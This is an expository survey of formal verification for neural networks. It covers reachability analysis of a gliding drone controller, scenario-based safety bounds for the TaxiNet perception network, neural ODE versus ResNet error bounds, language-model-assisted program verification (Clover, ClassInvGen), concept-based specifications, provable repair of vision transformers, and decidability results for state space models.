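A controller can satisfy a sensible specification and still make the machine unsafe. Suppose a cart is x meters to the right of a line, and once a second its controller moves it by u meters. The specification requires the controller always to push the cart toward the line. The rule u = −2.5x does this, but it pushes too hard, so the cart's next position is −1.5x. A cart that starts 1 meter from the line is 1.5 meters away on the other side after one second, and almost 58 meters away after ten. A proof that the controller meets its specification would be correct, but the cart would still crash. Ruling this out requires a proof either that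 every controller with the specified property keeps the machine safe, or that this particular closed-loop system is safe.

Reachability analysis can show that a system is safe by computing regions that contain every state it can enter from given starting states. The tool bounds the commands the network can issue in the starting states, then bounds where the machine can go during the next short time step, and repeats from the resulting region. If no region touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period the analysis covers.

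Small errors accumulate because each step starts from a region that is already too large. If the dynamics rotate a square of states by 45 degrees at every step and the tool can store only upright boxes, the smallest box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. The next step rotates that larger box, so after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true region has not grown. Zonotopes avoid this problem because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope, but the tool must approximate when the dynamics are nonlinear.

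### The gliding drone

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, tried both kinds of proof on a simulated drone. The drone is a few centimeters across and copies the winged seed of *Alsomitra macrocarpa*, the Javan cucumber. The seed weighs 314 milligrams, over 500 times as much as a dandelion's, yet falls at a similar speed because it glides. Swarms of such drones might one day monitor weather or pollution.

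The drone steers by shifting its center of mass. Every half second, a small network takes six numbers that describe the drone's motion, pitch and position, and outputs where the center of mass should be. The network has three hidden layers with six, four and one neurons. Kessler and colleagues trained it to imitate a conventional controller, using 24 commands from each of nine simulated flights.

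The drone should follow a line that descends at 45 degrees. With horizontal position x₅ and height x₆, the line is x₆ = −x₅, and the ideal specification is

|x₆(t) + x₅(t)| ≤ y* for every starting state and every time t ≥ t*.

The property is that after some time t*, the drone always stays within y* of the line. None of the tools used could prove this. Marabou, a network verifier, can't handle differential equations, and CORA, a reachability tool, can't handle unlimited time. KeYmaera X can prove properties with no time limit, but the drone's equations are more complex than those it currently handles.

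They therefore split the task. For the network alone, they wrote properties in Vehicle, a specification language that passes queries to Marabou, and looked for the threshold y* at which each proof succeeded. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses the worst small changes to each training input, and with training that used two differentiable logics, DL2 and Gödel.

| Property of the network | Ordinary | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel |
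|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the drone is above the line by at least y*, pitch down | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| If it is below the line by at least y*, pitch up | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| If it is within y* of the line at a moderate pitch, give a moderate command | failed | failed | – | – |
| If it is just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly, pitch up | any y* | any y* | any y* | any y* |

For the first two properties, a smaller threshold is better. But the drone's horizontal position ranged only from about 0.5 to 41.7, so a threshold of 42 is about the length of the whole flight. Kessler and colleagues called the region too wide to be useful in practice.

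They also checked how much the command could change near each training point. At a radius of 0.001 and the strictest limit, the proof succeeded for 17.0 percent of points with ordinary training and 23.9 percent with adversarial training. Success rates fell at larger radii, but the drop is hard to interpret because the formula divides the allowed change by the radius, so a larger radius also meant a stricter limit.

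For the whole system, Kessler and colleagues used CORA to try to prove that the drone would be within 2 of the line after 20 seconds. The proof succeeded for the adversarially trained network and failed for the ordinary one. They warned that some of the difference might come from how well each network had learned to imitate the original controller.

The successful proof covers only starting heights from 1.43 to 4.29, and the other five numbers had to start at exact values. Letting several of them vary made the regions grow exponentially until the program crashed. The researchers also had to simplify the equations, split the range of starting heights into pieces, and use time steps of a hundredth of a second. Some runs took over eight hours.

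The weakest premise is the physical model, which has two dimensions and no turbulence, but the real drone would drift in the wind. Kessler and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that even for such a simple system, the tools make it hard to tell how well a network will perform. Many of the obstacles were mundane. CORA didn't support rescaling the inputs to a common range, so the team added the rescaling to the network as extra layers. Marabou couldn't compare two outputs of one network, so they made a file containing two copies of the network. The project needed three programming languages. They concluded that the field needs tools that combine the strengths of network verifiers and reachability tools.

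### Splitting a task into scenarios

The drone's controller received the drone's exact position, but a machine with a camera has to estimate its position from images, usually with a network far too large to verify. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) replaces that network with a table of how often it makes each mistake.

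Their main example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an airplane's position and heading on a taxiway. They divided the possible positions and headings into 15 combinations, plus an error state for when the airplane strays too far. Using labeled images, they counted how often TaxiNet estimated each combination for each true one. Combining these counts with simple models of the controller and the airplane gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step.

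TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones, a difference that a single table would hide. Watson and colleagues therefore made a separate table for each condition, and defined a scenario as one condition lasting a fixed number of steps. For each scenario, they computed a matrix A of the probabilities of ending in each safe state from each starting state, and a list b of the probabilities of an error from each starting state. For two scenarios in a row, the matrix is A₁A₂ and the list is b₁ + A₁b₂, because an error can happen in the first scenario or, if the first ends safely, in the second.

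If the airplane starts on the centerline and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9, two bright scenarios of 20 steps each give an error probability of at most 3.0 percent. A bright scenario followed by a dark one gives 32.3 percent, and two dark ones give 55.1 percent. A simulated small race car had an error probability of up to 6.9 percent on four right turns and 33.8 percent on four left turns, so a designer would know to fix the left turns first.

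Often nobody knows the order of scenarios in advance. To cover every order, Watson and colleagues looked for a condition on the probabilities of the states that holds at the start of a scenario and provably holds again at the end, given that no error has occurred. If every scenario starting from this condition fails with probability at most ε, then any k of them in a row fail with probability at most

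1 − (1 − ε)^k.

In the paper's small example, a system has two safe states with error probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and neither state may have a probability above 0.7. The worst starting distribution gives the first state a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3, so ε must be at least 0.17. The paper gives 0.15, which is slightly too low, but this mistake doesn't affect the rule.

The rule is sound but can be very loose. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, ε was 0.306, so the bound on the error probability is 52 percent after two scenarios and 97 percent after ten. For the race car on straight track alone, ε was 0, so the bound stays at zero for any length of track.

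The proof of these bounds relies on tables estimated from samples. In at least 239 bright images taken when the airplane was near the centerline and pointing well to one side, TaxiNet never reported that it was near the centerline and pointing well to the other side. The model therefore gives this mistake zero probability, though by the earlier calculation 239 samples without the mistake support only an upper bound of a little over 1 percent on its rate. The model also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the current state and lighting. But glare that causes a mistake in one frame will probably cause one in the next, and repeated mistakes are more dangerous than scattered ones. Watson and colleagues said readers should take the error probabilities "with a grain of salt", but argued that the method can still reveal useful trends. They planned to extend it to continuous states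 and gradual changes in conditions.

Other researchers model the sensor and verify the perception network itself. Watson and colleagues classed the Montreal paper *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* as one that learns the sensor model from data. This approach keeps more detail but generally works only for networks of modest size.

### Continuous and discrete models

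Machines move continuously, but most neural networks compute in separate steps. A residual network, or ResNet, adds a correction to its input, so one block turns u into u + f(u). A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, uses f as a rate of change. Its state starts at u at time 0 and follows dx/dt = f(x) until time 1. The ResNet block is a rough approximation of the neural ODE that covers this interval in a single step.

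Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, bounded the gap. By Taylor's theorem, the neural ODE's output minus the ResNet's output equals

½ f′(x) f(x)

at some state x along the way, where f′ measures how quickly f changes. For f(x) = −0.2x and a start at 1, the neural ODE ends at about 0.819 and the ResNet at 0.8, a gap of 0.019. The formula becomes 0.02x, and x stays between 0.819 and 1, so it correctly places the gap between 0.016 and 0.02. With several state variables, the right x may differ from one variable to the next. The derivation overlooks this, but the box in their experiment bounds each variable separately and remains valid.

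As with δ-equivalent networks, a bound on the difference between two models can transfer a safety proof from one to the other. If every output of one model is at least 0.1 inside the safe region and the two models differ by at most 0.04, every output of the other is at least 0.06 inside. If they could differ by 0.15, the result would be "unknown". On a test system with five variables, Sayed and colleagues bounded the difference by 0.064, where an earlier method gave 0.64. The new bound was tight enough to prove each model safe from an analysis of the other, but the earlier one was not.

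The method saves less work than this suggests. To find the bound, a reachability tool has to enclose every state the neural ODE passes through, including its final outputs, which could then be checked directly. Faster ways to compute these enclosures would help, and *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) offers one, with looser results. The 2025 paper also covers only smooth functions and a single ResNet block, and leaves ReLU and multiple blocks to future work.

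If engineers trained the neural ODE on measurements of a real machine, there is also a gap between the neural ODE and the machine. The same arithmetic would cover this gap if someone could prove it is smaller than the remaining 0.06. Measurements alone can't prove that for every state, because they only sample the machine's behavior.

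## Language models and other large models

The drone controller has only 11 neurons in its hidden layers, and the tools still had difficulty with proofs about it. Large language models have billions of parameters, but SAIV researchers have combined proof with large models in two ways. Some try to prove a property of the model itself. Others have a language model write code, specifications or parts of a proof, and check the output with a conventional tool. In the second approach, the model's size hardly matters because the proof is about what the model wrote.

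Judging by their titles, five of the 22 papers in the two volumes deal with language models or other large models. In the Montreal volume, as listed on dblp, *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* and *Concept-Based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* study large models, and *Clover* pairs a language model with a proof tool. In the Zagreb volume, *On the Complexity of Formal Reasoning in State Space Models* studies the models, and *ClassInvGen* uses a language model to write class invariants. No Zagreb title mentions a proof about a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Some posters may have presented one, but Giacobbe and Lukina did not list the poster titles.

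### Clover

To prove something about a program, a programmer usually adds formal annotations to the code. A precondition must hold when a function starts, and a postcondition must hold when it finishes. For a function that returns the largest number m in an array, the precondition is that the array isn't empty, and the postconditions are that m is in the array and no element exceeds it. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can automatically prove that the code meets these annotations.

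Such a proof is worth little if the annotations are too weak. If the programmer forgot to require that m is an element, a function that returned the largest number plus one would pass too. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tries to catch such mistakes by also using a docstring, a plain-language description of the function. It compares the code, the annotations and the docstring in pairs, in both directions, which makes six checks. One is the ordinary Dafny proof. In the other five, GPT-4 writes one part from another, and Clover compares the result with the original.

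| Check | What GPT-4 writes | What decides the result | Correct programs that passed, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code against annotations | Nothing | Dafny proves that the code meets the annotations | 60 |
| Annotations to code | New code | Both versions give the same output on five test inputs | 57 |
| Docstring to code | New code | Both versions give the same output on five test inputs | 56 |
| Docstring to annotations | New annotations | Dafny proves that the two sets are equivalent | 53 |
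| Annotations to docstring | New docstring | GPT-4 judges whether the two mean the same | 60 |
| Code to docstring | New docstring | GPT-4 judges whether the two mean the same | 60 |

Only two of the six checks end in a proof. A check counted as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

The test set had 60 textbook-level programs and four faulty variants of each. All 240 variants passed the ordinary Dafny proof. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs with one attempt per check and 52 (87 percent) with ten. It accepted no faulty variants in either case, but this required combining the checks. Of the 60 variants whose annotations and docstring were both too weak, the strictest check rejected only 43 at ten attempts, and the other checks rejected the rest.

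With no wrong acceptances among 240 faulty programs, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below about 1.25 percent if the faults were a random sample of the mistakes language models make. However, the researchers had designed these faults themselves.

Clover also found faults that nobody had planted in MBPP-DFY-50, a set of 50 Dafny programs that people had translated from Python. Of the 33 programs it could handle, it rejected nine. Three of those were correct, but six were faulty: five had docstrings that contradicted their preconditions, and one had a postcondition too weak to express what its docstring required.

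In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote both code and annotations from the docstring alone, with 20 tries for each of the 60 programs. It got 41 programs right at least once. Clover accepted a correct version of 39 of them and no incorrect versions.

Clover tests whether a program's code, annotations and docstring are consistent, but a consistent program can still be wrong. Suppose a user wants the sensor reading furthest from zero, but the docstring asks for the largest reading. If the code and annotations follow the docstring, all six checks can pass, yet for the readings −9 and 4 the program returns 4 instead of −9. The test set had no cases like this. Sun, Sheng and colleagues left out variants with changes to all three parts, partly because a consistent variant would be a correct version of some other program. That is reasonable for a test set, but a person still has to read the docstring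 and decide whether it describes the right program.

GPT-4 could also make the same mistake twice, because it both does all the rewriting and judges the docstrings. It often failed to notice when one docstring contained information that the other lacked.

These figures are out of date, because GPT-4 is several generations old. A 2026 result covers one part of the task, the loop invariants that proofs about loops depend on. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. For example, if a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n, the running total after i passes is i(i + 1)/2. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program.

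*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose loop invariants for existing C programs. The tool accepts a proposal only if a conventional verifier, ESBMC, proves that it works. The best model, with 120 billion parameters, helped solve 431 of 499 problems (86.4 percent). A simple symbolic search solved 75 problems without a language model. The method is sound as long as ESBMC is, but the problems came with the properties to prove, so the results don't test whether the models can identify the properties a user wants proved.

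### Class invariants

Larger programs often consist of classes, which bundle data with the methods that may change it. A class invariant is a statement about the data that holds before and after every call to a public method. For a bank account, the invariant might be that the balance is never negative. To prove this, one shows that a new account starts at zero or more, that a deposit never lowers the balance, and that a withdrawal goes through only if the account holds enough money. The invariant then holds after any sequence of deposits and withdrawals.

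*ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to find such invariants for C++ classes. GPT-4o reads the code, starting with any smaller classes that the main one depends on, and writes candidate invariants as executable checks. It also writes test programs that call the class's methods. ClassInvGen inserts each candidate at the start and end of every public method and runs the test suite that covers the most lines of code. If a candidate fails, GPT-4o receives the error message and can try up to three times to repair the candidate.

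GPT-4o wrote an average of 25 candidates for each of nine standard data structures, and 77 percent passed a separate set of unit tests. After filtering, an average of 17 remained, and all of them passed. One round of repairs raised the average to 22, and all of those passed too.

An invariant can be true and still useless, so the researchers also made small changes to the programs to see which ones the invariants would detect. The invariants caught 118, or about 11 percent, of the 1,057 altered programs that the existing unit tests had missed. The results ranged from 33 of 101 for a vector (a list that can grow) to none of 84 for a self-balancing search tree.

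One of the paper's examples shows that an invariant can pass tests and still be wrong. In a search tree, smaller values belong on the left and larger ones on the right. The repaired invariant for this property also requires every value to be strictly between the smallest and largest numbers its data type can hold, so a valid tree that stores the smallest possible integer would fail the check. The paper's sample tests insert 5, 10 and 20, which would not reveal the problem.

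Daikon, an older tool that infers invariants from program runs, made cruder mistakes. It concluded that the elements of a vector are always in increasing order because the tests happened to add them that way. Seven of its 47 invariants passed the unit tests but were wrong.

The researchers also tried ClassInvGen on Z3, the solver Dafny uses for its proofs. For one class of 1,635 lines, GPT-4o produced 56 invariants. One of Z3's main authors judged 11 distinct ones correct and useful, including two that the developers had already written and the researchers had hidden from GPT-4o. Two were wrong, and most of the rest were repetitive or trivial. These results are good enough for a developer who reviews the suggestions, but anyone who wants a guarantee still has to prove the invariants worth keeping.

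### One model as vocabulary for another

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model, CLIP, to express specifications in terms of concepts, because nobody can define "truck" in terms of pixels. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, turns any image or sentence into a vector (a list of 512 numbers). The vectors for matching images and sentences point in similar directions, so captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" give a direction for the concept "metallic".

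The classifier they wanted to verify was ResNet18, which also turns an image into 512 numbers before its last layer picks a class. A typical specification was that if ResNet18 predicts "truck", the concept "metallic" must be stronger in the image than the concept "tail". To connect the two models, Mangal and colleagues fitted a map z = Mw + d, which converts ResNet18's numbers w into an estimate z of CLIP's. The strength of a concept with direction q is the cosine of the angle between z and q. Since the length of z affects both concepts equally, it cancels, and "metallic is stronger than tail" becomes

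z · q₁/‖q₁‖ > z · q₂/‖q₂‖.

This is linear in w, as is ResNet18's last layer, so the whole specification becomes a set of linear inequalities. A standard solver decided each one within a few seconds and could also find the worst violation, which shows how badly a specification fails.

Verification is fast because it leaves out the layers that turn pixels into w, which make up most of the network. The proof covers every w in a box around the values that ResNet18 computed for known images of a class. One can check whether it covers a new photograph by running the omitted layers and seeing whether the resulting w lies in the box.

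The method's main weakness is the meaning of its concepts. The fitted map accounted for about 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's numbers on test images. In one case, CLIP recognized an airplane, but the numbers mapped from ResNet18 indicated a ship. Mangal and colleagues checked their concepts against labeled images and found that most comparisons between concepts came out as expected. They acknowledged that the proofs are sound only relative to this interpretation of the concepts. A proof about "metallic" is about a direction in CLIP, which may not match what a person means by the word.

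Corina Păsăreanu, who co-wrote the paper, gave a 2025 keynote at CAV, not SAIV, in which she discussed using vision-language models to analyze other networks. According to the abstract in CAV's *Keynotes*, she also covered an axiomatic approach to validating mechanistic interpretations of transformers. A mechanistic interpretation describes what a network's internal parts compute. The axioms are conditions the description must meet, so researchers can test it instead of judging whether it sounds plausible.

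### Repairing transformers

The only Montreal title that includes the word "transformers" is *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024). The paper presents PRoViT, a method that adjusts a model's parameters so that the model is guaranteed to classify every image in a given list correctly. The method keeps the adjustment small to protect the model's existing correct classifications.

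Such a repair is easiest in the last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers v, and the last layer gives class c the score w_c · v + b_c. If only the last layer may change, v stays fixed, and the correct class c wins if

(w_c − w_j) · v + b_c − b_j > 0 for every other class j.

The condition is linear in the weights, so a linear program can search for a small change to them that satisfies it for every listed image at once. The guarantee doesn't extend to other images, even a slightly brighter copy of a listed one. Anyone can check the guarantee by running the repaired model on the listed images, so the hard part is finding the change.

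*RepTran* (2026), which presents a rival repair method, reports that PRoViT's linear programming variant ran out of time on five of nine benchmarks from one image dataset, and that a faster variant that relies on ordinary fine-tuning overfitted the listed images. *WARP* (2026) extends provable repair to transformers that classify text. When there are only two classes, the last layer has few weights to adjust and may be unable to satisfy the conditions for a long list of sentences, so WARP changes the layer before it.

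### What no algorithm can decide

Proofs about longer inputs face a more basic obstacle. A state space model is an alternative to the transformer for text and other sequences. It reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers h by the rule

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + B(x_t),

where x_t represents the current symbol. A network then turns the result into an output, and a model can have several such layers. The Zagreb extended abstract on these models dealt with how hard it is to reason about them formally. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, proved theorems on the same subject.

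They studied whether a model that accepts or rejects its input accepts any input at all. Many verification problems reduce to this question. To prove that a filter rejects every message containing a banned word, for example, a verifier can check whether the filter accepts any message that contains the word.

No algorithm can answer this question for every model. Alsmann and Lange proved this by building models that check supposed records of a Minsky machine's run. A Minsky machine is a simple computer with two counters that can carry out any computation. The model's first layer tracks the counters, the second checks that each step follows from the one before, and the third adds up any errors. The model accepts only a correct record of a run that halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a model accepts at least one input could also tell whether any given program eventually halts,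 which is impossible.

The proof requires numbers whose precision can grow with the input length, even if only logarithmically. Real models use a fixed number of bits and often limit the input length, and either restriction makes the question decidable. The computation needed to decide it depends partly on the matrix A, which is fixed in a time-invariant model. In a diagonal model, A can change with the input but has nonzero entries only on its diagonal.

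| Restriction | Time-invariant models | Diagonal models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the input length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Input has at most n symbols | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Every number has b bits | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |

The last two rows give the complexity in terms of n and b themselves, not the number of digits in them. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known method finds them in polynomial time in every case. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, although they need only a polynomial amount of memory.

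Fixed precision makes the question decidable because the model can be in only finitely many internal states. With L layers, d numbers per layer and b bits per number, there are at most 2^(Ldb) states. If the model accepts a long enough input, it must pass through some state twice, and cutting out the part of the input between the two visits leaves a shorter input that it also accepts. A verifier therefore only has to search inputs up to a certain length. But even a toy model with two layers of four 8-bit numbers can have 2^64 states, about 18 billion billion. Very low precision doesn't remove the difficulty either, since the PSPACE-hardness result holds with only six bits.

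These results concern the worst case. Branch and bound can also take exponentially many steps on a ReLU network, yet α,β-CROWN, which uses this method, solves most of its competition instances. For sequence models, the theorems rule out a verifier that is both sound and complete at unlimited precision, but not useful tools for particular models or properties. Alsmann and Lange cite similar complexity results for transformers, so switching to them would not avoid the problem.

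### The size of the models

If a model can encounter only finitely many situations, a verifier can run it on each one without analyzing its weights. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Groß, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies this approach to language models that choose actions in a simulated environment. The tool describes the current state in a prompt, reads the model's reply as an action, and works out which states can follow. Once the tool has covered every reachable state, the model checker Storm determines whether the system meets a safety property, such as a limit on the probability of an accident.

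This method has no built-in limit on the number of parameters, because a larger model only adds computation to each reply. The method is limited by the number of states, since each one needs its own prompt. A robot on a 10-by-10 grid has 100 positions, so the method needs at most 100 prompts. If the robot's choice also depended on its last five moves, with four possible directions each, the method could need over 100,000. One reply per state also isn't enough if the model samples its replies at random.

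Methods that follow the computation through the weights have handled much smaller models. *CertViT*, a 2023 paper on certified robustness, reported that one earlier family of methods was limited to 6 million parameters, when vision transformers had between 5 and 660 million. The largest network in VNN-COMP in 2024 and 2025 was an older, non-transformer image classifier with 138 million parameters. The language model that Pirzada and colleagues used to write loop invariants was about 870 times larger.
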